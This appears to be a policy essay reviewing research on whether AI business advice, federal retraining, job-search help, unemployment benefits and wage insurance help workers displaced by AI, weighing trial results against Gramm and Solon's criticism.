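AI could still help people who start businesses out of need if it made those businesses more successful. The best test so far is *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. From May to November 2023, half of the owners could consult a business adviser based on GPT-4 by phone. The owners ran food and drink businesses, farms and car washes, among others, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

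On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but followed different parts of it.

If the same happened with displaced workers, AI advice would help those who already had good business judgement and could harm the rest. A first-time founder has had little chance to develop that judgement. But the Kenyan owners already had businesses, and they used a model that is now more than three years old. A newer model might give owners fewer bad suggestions to choose from, and it could prompt them for the results of one price cut before suggesting another.

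Practice with AI might build some of the missing judgement. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool scored 67.6 percent on their business plans, against 60.5 percent for those who did not. The study had only 52 students, the difference was barely statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans with real customers.

Even experienced founders don't always know what to use AI for. *Mapping AI into Production*, a trial with 515 fast-growing startups, gave some of them examples of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44 percent more uses for it than the others. A displaced worker starting a business alone has fewer people to learn from, so a business class or a local mentor might help her get more out of a chatbot.

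Trials with people who depend on self-employment are under way. Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, describes one that gives business owners in Kampala an AI mentor to help them understand their customers and attract more. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) describes another in Tanzania, among people who sell food or handicrafts in crowded markets with little capital. It is due to finish at the end of December 2026. Laid-off American office workers have more schooling and easier access to customers online, but they too would often enter crowded markets with little money.

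## Whether government transition programmes work

About 70 percent of the people who leave America's main federal employment programme are in work within a year. That is weak evidence that the programme works, because many of them would have found jobs anyway. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, point out that these figures have no comparison group. The best comparison comes from assigning help by lottery, which researchers have done for decades to test government programmes.

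Gramm and Solon think government transition programmes have such a poor record that expanding support for workers displaced by AI "could idle tens of millions of workers". Their criticism covers several kinds of help, which affect work differently. A training course deliberately keeps people out of work while they study, whereas wage insurance pays nothing until they have a job.

### Training places assigned by lottery

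Congress has rebuilt its main training programme several times, and evaluators ran large randomised trials of two versions. The first was the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which mostly served poor people rather than displaced workers. In the late 1980s, evaluators randomly chose which of about 20,000 applicants could enrol and which had to wait 18 months. Adults who could enrol earned modestly more over the next two and a half years, but young people did not. After five years, government auditors found no statistically significant gain for any group.

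The second trial, which began in 2011, tested the Workforce Investment Act (WIA). Everyone could use basic services such as job listings. Some people, chosen at random, could also get one-to-one help from staff, and others could get both staff help and money for a course. Staff help raised earnings over the next 30 months, but adding money for a course did not raise them further. Many people who were refused the money found a course elsewhere, so the trial is a better test of the funding than of training itself.

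The training was also fairly modest. Under the current version, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), about 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers, which cost $500 million in total, or $2,500 each. They choose from more than 75,000 courses without figures that would let them compare how earlier students did. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 percent of participants end up in low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant, with little chance of promotion.

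### Why two studies of the trade programme disagree

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered much more. A typical trainee got about $10,000 a year for two years of training and another $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits. Gramm and Solon are right that people outside the programme got back to work sooner. But workers generally had to train to keep the extended benefits, so some delay was part of the design. The programme is worth having only if better jobs later make up for the delay.

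*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) found that the programme had not raised participants' employment or earnings by the fourth year. The study matched participants who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006 with similar manufacturing workers from the same areas who claimed ordinary unemployment insurance. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with 6 weeks for the others, and were much more likely to earn a credential. They worked less in the first two years. In the fourth year they worked 33 weeks, compared with 35 for the other group, and earned about $3,300 less. Equitable Growth reports that the study put the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

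Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a much more favourable result by using the fact that some Labor Department investigators approved far more applications than others. Investigators had to decide whether imports had caused each layoff, and similar groups of workers could get different answers depending on who read their application, almost as if by lottery.

Workers who took up the programme gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total. About a third of the gain came from higher wages, and the rest came from working more.

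| | Matched study | Investigator study |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Schochet and colleagues | Hyman |
| Compared with | Similar people claiming ordinary unemployment insurance | Similar workers whose cases went to stricter investigators |
| Followed for | Four years | Ten years |
| Main result | About $3,300 less pay in the fourth year | About $50,000 more pay over ten years |
| Main weakness | The two groups may have differed in ways nobody measured | The result applies best to borderline cases |

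The length of the studies explains part of the disagreement. Most of the cost of a two-year course comes early, so a four-year study counts nearly all of the lost pay but only the start of any gain. Participants in the matched study were also at a disadvantage because many finished their courses in the middle of the 2007–2009 recession, while most of the people they were compared with had gone back to work before it began.

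The participants may also have had worse prospects from the start than the people they were compared with. A machinist whose brother-in-law can get him a job next month has little reason to sign up for a two-year course, and matching people by age and previous wage doesn't account for such connections. Schochet and colleagues tested how much the comparison group mattered by looking only at people who had run out of unemployment benefits. Among them, the programme appeared to raise employment in the final quarter and to have no effect on earnings. The researchers regard this as the most favourable estimate, since access to the programme may affect who uses up their benefits.

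Hyman's method deals better with these hidden differences, so his result deserves more weight. But the programme was expensive. He estimates that the money spent on it and the pay trainees gave up earned society a return of between zero (breaking even) and 9.1 percent a year. He considers this range conservative, partly because some workers in his approved group never used the programme.

The extra pay had also disappeared by the tenth year, but only in states with short courses. Hyman suspects that the skills these courses taught became obsolete. AI could make newly taught skills obsolete sooner.

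Older workers gained least. In the matched study, younger participants had roughly caught up in employment by the middle of the third year, but older ones were still behind at the end of the fourth. The choice of training also mattered. Of those who trained for a particular occupation, 37 percent were working in it at the end. The share was over half for health practitioners but about a third for office work, which is discouraging for displaced clerks who want to stay in office work.

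Kennedy also wanted the programme to make freer trade politically acceptable, and the evidence on this is more encouraging. One study that Equitable Growth reviews finds that voters punished the party in power more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses, especially where officials had turned down more applications for help. Another finds that counties with a history of successful applications later asked for less protection from imports. This supports the argument that helping displaced workers can limit a backlash against AI, but only if the help reaches them. During the surge of Chinese imports in the mid-2000s, fewer than 50,000 people a year entered the programme's training.

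### Federal training and workers exposed to AI

The most hopeful results for workers exposed to AI come from the current federal programme. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024. It compares trainees with similar people who received only job-search help at the same kind of job centre. Before 2020, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,000 a quarter more than the comparison group. By 2022–2024 the difference was about $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year. Most of the gain came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI.

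Jacobs and Canedy studied 23 million records from the same system and were far less impressed. Of the participants whose jobs they could trace, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Few moved into work that was harder to automate.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because only about 5 percent of the people in the 23 million records received any training. The rest mostly got lighter help, such as job matching and advice, and Hyman, Lahey and colleagues compared their trainees with people like these. Jacobs and Canedy also found better results among trainees. About three-quarters of them earned more after the programme than before, after adjusting for inflation, and 39 percent moved to jobs with fewer routine mental tasks, compared with roughly 22 percent of other participants.

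The two teams also measured different things. Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine a job was, which was a good guide to what earlier computers could automate but is a poor one to what AI can do. The most common job after training was lorry driver, at 16 percent. A customer service agent who becomes a lorry driver has moved away from work that a chatbot can do, but her new job may be just as routine, and it carries a separate risk from self-driving lorries.

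The training may not account for all of the $3,000, because staff at the job centres have to approve each trainee and may choose the people most likely to succeed. Suppose determined job seekers earn $2,000 a quarter more than others, whether or not they take a course. If three-quarters of trainees are determined but only a quarter of the comparison group are, the trainees will earn $1,000 a quarter more on average even if the course has no effect.

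People also tend to enrol after an unusually bad spell, so their pay would probably have recovered somewhat without a course. Jacobs and Canedy think this explains much of the trainees' success, because before the programme they had earned only about half as much as other participants. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing people with similar prior earnings. However, they could not match people on determination, and followed them for only three quarters after the programme.

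Selection of this kind could explain why trainees appear to gain so much while most participants change so little. It doesn't easily explain why the gain tripled, unless job centres became much better at choosing trainees or employers began to reward determination more. A shortage of workers is a more likely explanation for the increase. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found in the August 2025 version of their paper that the gains came mainly from the years when employers had the most trouble filling jobs. Some of the benefit is probably real, but the WIA trial found no gain from offering training money at random, so $3,000 a quarter is too much to promise a typical displaced clerk.

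In that version, trainees from exposed occupations who aimed for another occupation highly exposed to AI gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than the average for all trainees from exposed occupations. A displaced clerk might therefore do better to train for nursing than for a different kind of office work.

Apprenticeships had the highest success rate in Jacobs and Canedy's records, but they made up only about 2 percent of federal training in 2023–24. Apprentices have an employer from the start, so they avoid learning a trade that nobody nearby is hiring for. But that employer also selected them, so some of their success may have little to do with the training.

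### Help with the job search

Job-search help is cheaper than training and has better evidence behind it. In *A randomized experiment on improving job search skills of older unemployed workers*, de Groot and van der Klaauw (2026) tested a Dutch programme that taught older unemployed people to find jobs through friends, relatives and former colleagues. The study covered about 50,000 people. Taking part raised the share who left unemployment benefits by 4.4 percentage points. The programme cost €470 per person and reduced benefit payments by about €715, saving the government about €245 per participant.

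Many of these participants must have found work rather than just leaving benefits, because higher earnings made up for the benefits they lost. This is direct evidence against the claim that government support keeps people out of work. The result is also better than that of Bob Emploi, a French website that gave automated advice, though the two programmes differed in much more than whether a person or a computer gave the advice.

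The effect was small, about four extra people in every hundred, and it depended on the trainer and on who else was in the group. That may make the programme hard to expand quickly. A government that suddenly needed ten times as many trainers would probably have to hire some less skilled ones.

### Longer unemployment benefits

The strongest support for Gramm and Solon's charge concerns unemployment benefits. They cite the finding that an extra week of benefits keeps people out of work for up to a day longer, and note that many people find jobs around the time their benefits run out. Some could presumably have started sooner, but others may have run out of money and taken a job they didn't want.

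Extra weeks of benefits delay people's return to work too briefly to do the damage Gramm and Solon fear. Suppose AI displaces 1.45 million American workers a year and each gets 13 more weeks of benefits. If each stays out of work for 13 more days, about 52,000 more people will be out of work at any given time, on top of the roughly 725,000 who would be anyway. To keep ten million more people out of work, each displaced worker would have to stay out almost seven years longer. Gramm and Solon also have in mind permanent subsidies and a guaranteed income, which could have larger effects, but research on a few extra weeks of benefits can't show what those would be.

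Longer benefits also keep some people looking for work. The American evidence that Levy Yeyati uses implies that ten more weeks of benefits would keep about two more in every hundred long-term unemployed people searching after six months, if none of them found a job in the meantime. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what Gramm and Solon expect.

Benefits may also help protect wages. In parts of the United States where industry adopted many robots between 2000 and 2007, the damage to wages was smaller if unemployment benefits were more generous, particularly for workers without a college degree. Places with generous benefits may have differed in other ways, so the benefits may not explain the whole difference in wages.

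For many displaced workers, the larger problem is getting little or no support. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share of jobless people who receive benefits is near a record low, partly because several states have cut the number of weeks they pay for. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300 in all. A clerk taking a 40-week course there would have no benefits for the last 28 weeks.

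Other workers besides recent graduates can't claim unemployment insurance either. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* expects the rules to exclude millions of workers whom AI may affect. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group, warns in *Unemployment Insurance System Unprepared for Another Recession* that the number left out will grow substantially in the next recession unless the federal government steps in. Black workers are especially likely to live in the states with the strictest rules.

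### Wage insurance

Wage insurance has the strongest results of any programme here. From 2009, workers aged 50 or over who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance could take a lower-paid job and receive half the difference between their old and new pay. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year got $5,000 a year. Payments lasted up to two years and were capped at $10,000 in total, and nobody earning more than $50,000 in the new job could claim.

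Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure the effect of wage insurance. A worker who loses her job at 50 is much like one who loses it at 49, except that the older worker can get wage insurance. But disability benefit rules also loosen at 50, which draws some people out of work. To correct for this, they made the same comparison among workers whose applications for trade assistance had failed, and subtracted that difference. Their data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

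| Outcome for workers who could get wage insurance | Effect |
|---|---|
| Chance of being in work in the first two years | 8 to 17 percentage points higher |
| Chance of being in work after four years | No difference |
| Time before the next job | About three months shorter |
| Total earnings over four years, not counting the payments | Over $18,000 higher |

Similar workers who were just too young to qualify earned an average of $68,630 over the four years, so the gain was about 26 percent. Three months is also far more than the two weeks that better résumés might save. But the comparison workers averaged only about $17,000 a year, so many must have been unemployed for a long time, and three months was a smaller share of their time without work than it would be of a six-month job search.

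Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that wage insurance got people back to work sooner. They found no sign of the lower wages or worse jobs that economists had worried about, perhaps because people who search for longer tend to get worse offers. But wage insurance didn't help workers move into growing industries, as supporters had hoped it would.

The programme more than paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. On this evidence, the opposite of Gramm and Solon's charge is true for wage insurance.

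The effects of wage insurance depend heavily on the scheme's rules. A Canadian trial paid a more generous 75 percent of the difference between old and new wages, but only to people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few participants did, and the effects were modest. In the American study, more than 40 percent of the eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks. Workers also have to be willing to use the scheme, and only about a third of those in the Milken–Harris poll said they would take a lower-paid job with wage insurance.

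### If far more people lose their jobs

The results for wage insurance come from a very small programme. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims could get it, and employers didn't know which applicants were eligible. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, employers might offer lower pay, knowing the government would make up part of the difference. An insured worker might also take a job that another displaced worker would have got, in which case the other worker would stay on benefits and the government would save nothing.

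Wage insurance worked about as well in places with high unemployment as in those with low unemployment. At the average payment of $5,600, covering 1.45 million people would cost about $8 billion before any savings. But the study covers people around 50, so the effect on a 30-year-old is unknown.

Job-search help could lose more of its value. Altmann and colleagues found that online advice became less effective when most job seekers in a region received it. Learning to use personal contacts may work better than such advice if it uncovers vacancies that employers never advertise. But if an insurance company lays off a whole office, many of the former colleagues a clerk might turn to will be looking for work too.

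The evidence is mixed on whether training would work better or worse in a slump. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found the largest gains when employers were short of workers, which suggests that training would help least when many people needed it. But a review they cite, covering more than 200 evaluations, found signs that employment programmes work better when jobs are scarce. Hyman's study of the trade programme also offers some hope, because in areas with high unemployment the programme made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Moving would help much less if AI displaced clerks everywhere at once.

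Cost is also a problem. Giving 1.45 million people a $2,500 voucher would cost about $3.6 billion a year, but the randomised trials give little reason to expect the vouchers to help much. Two years of training and benefits as generous as the trade programme's would cost about $72 billion for each year's displaced workers, and colleges would have to find places for them.

The case for unemployment benefits gets stronger as layoffs increase. If four hundred displaced clerks are competing for forty vacancies and one waits an extra two weeks before taking a job, another can take it instead, so the delay hardly affects how many people are in work. Benefits also require no new teachers or trainers, though state computer systems would have to process claims better than they did in the pandemic.
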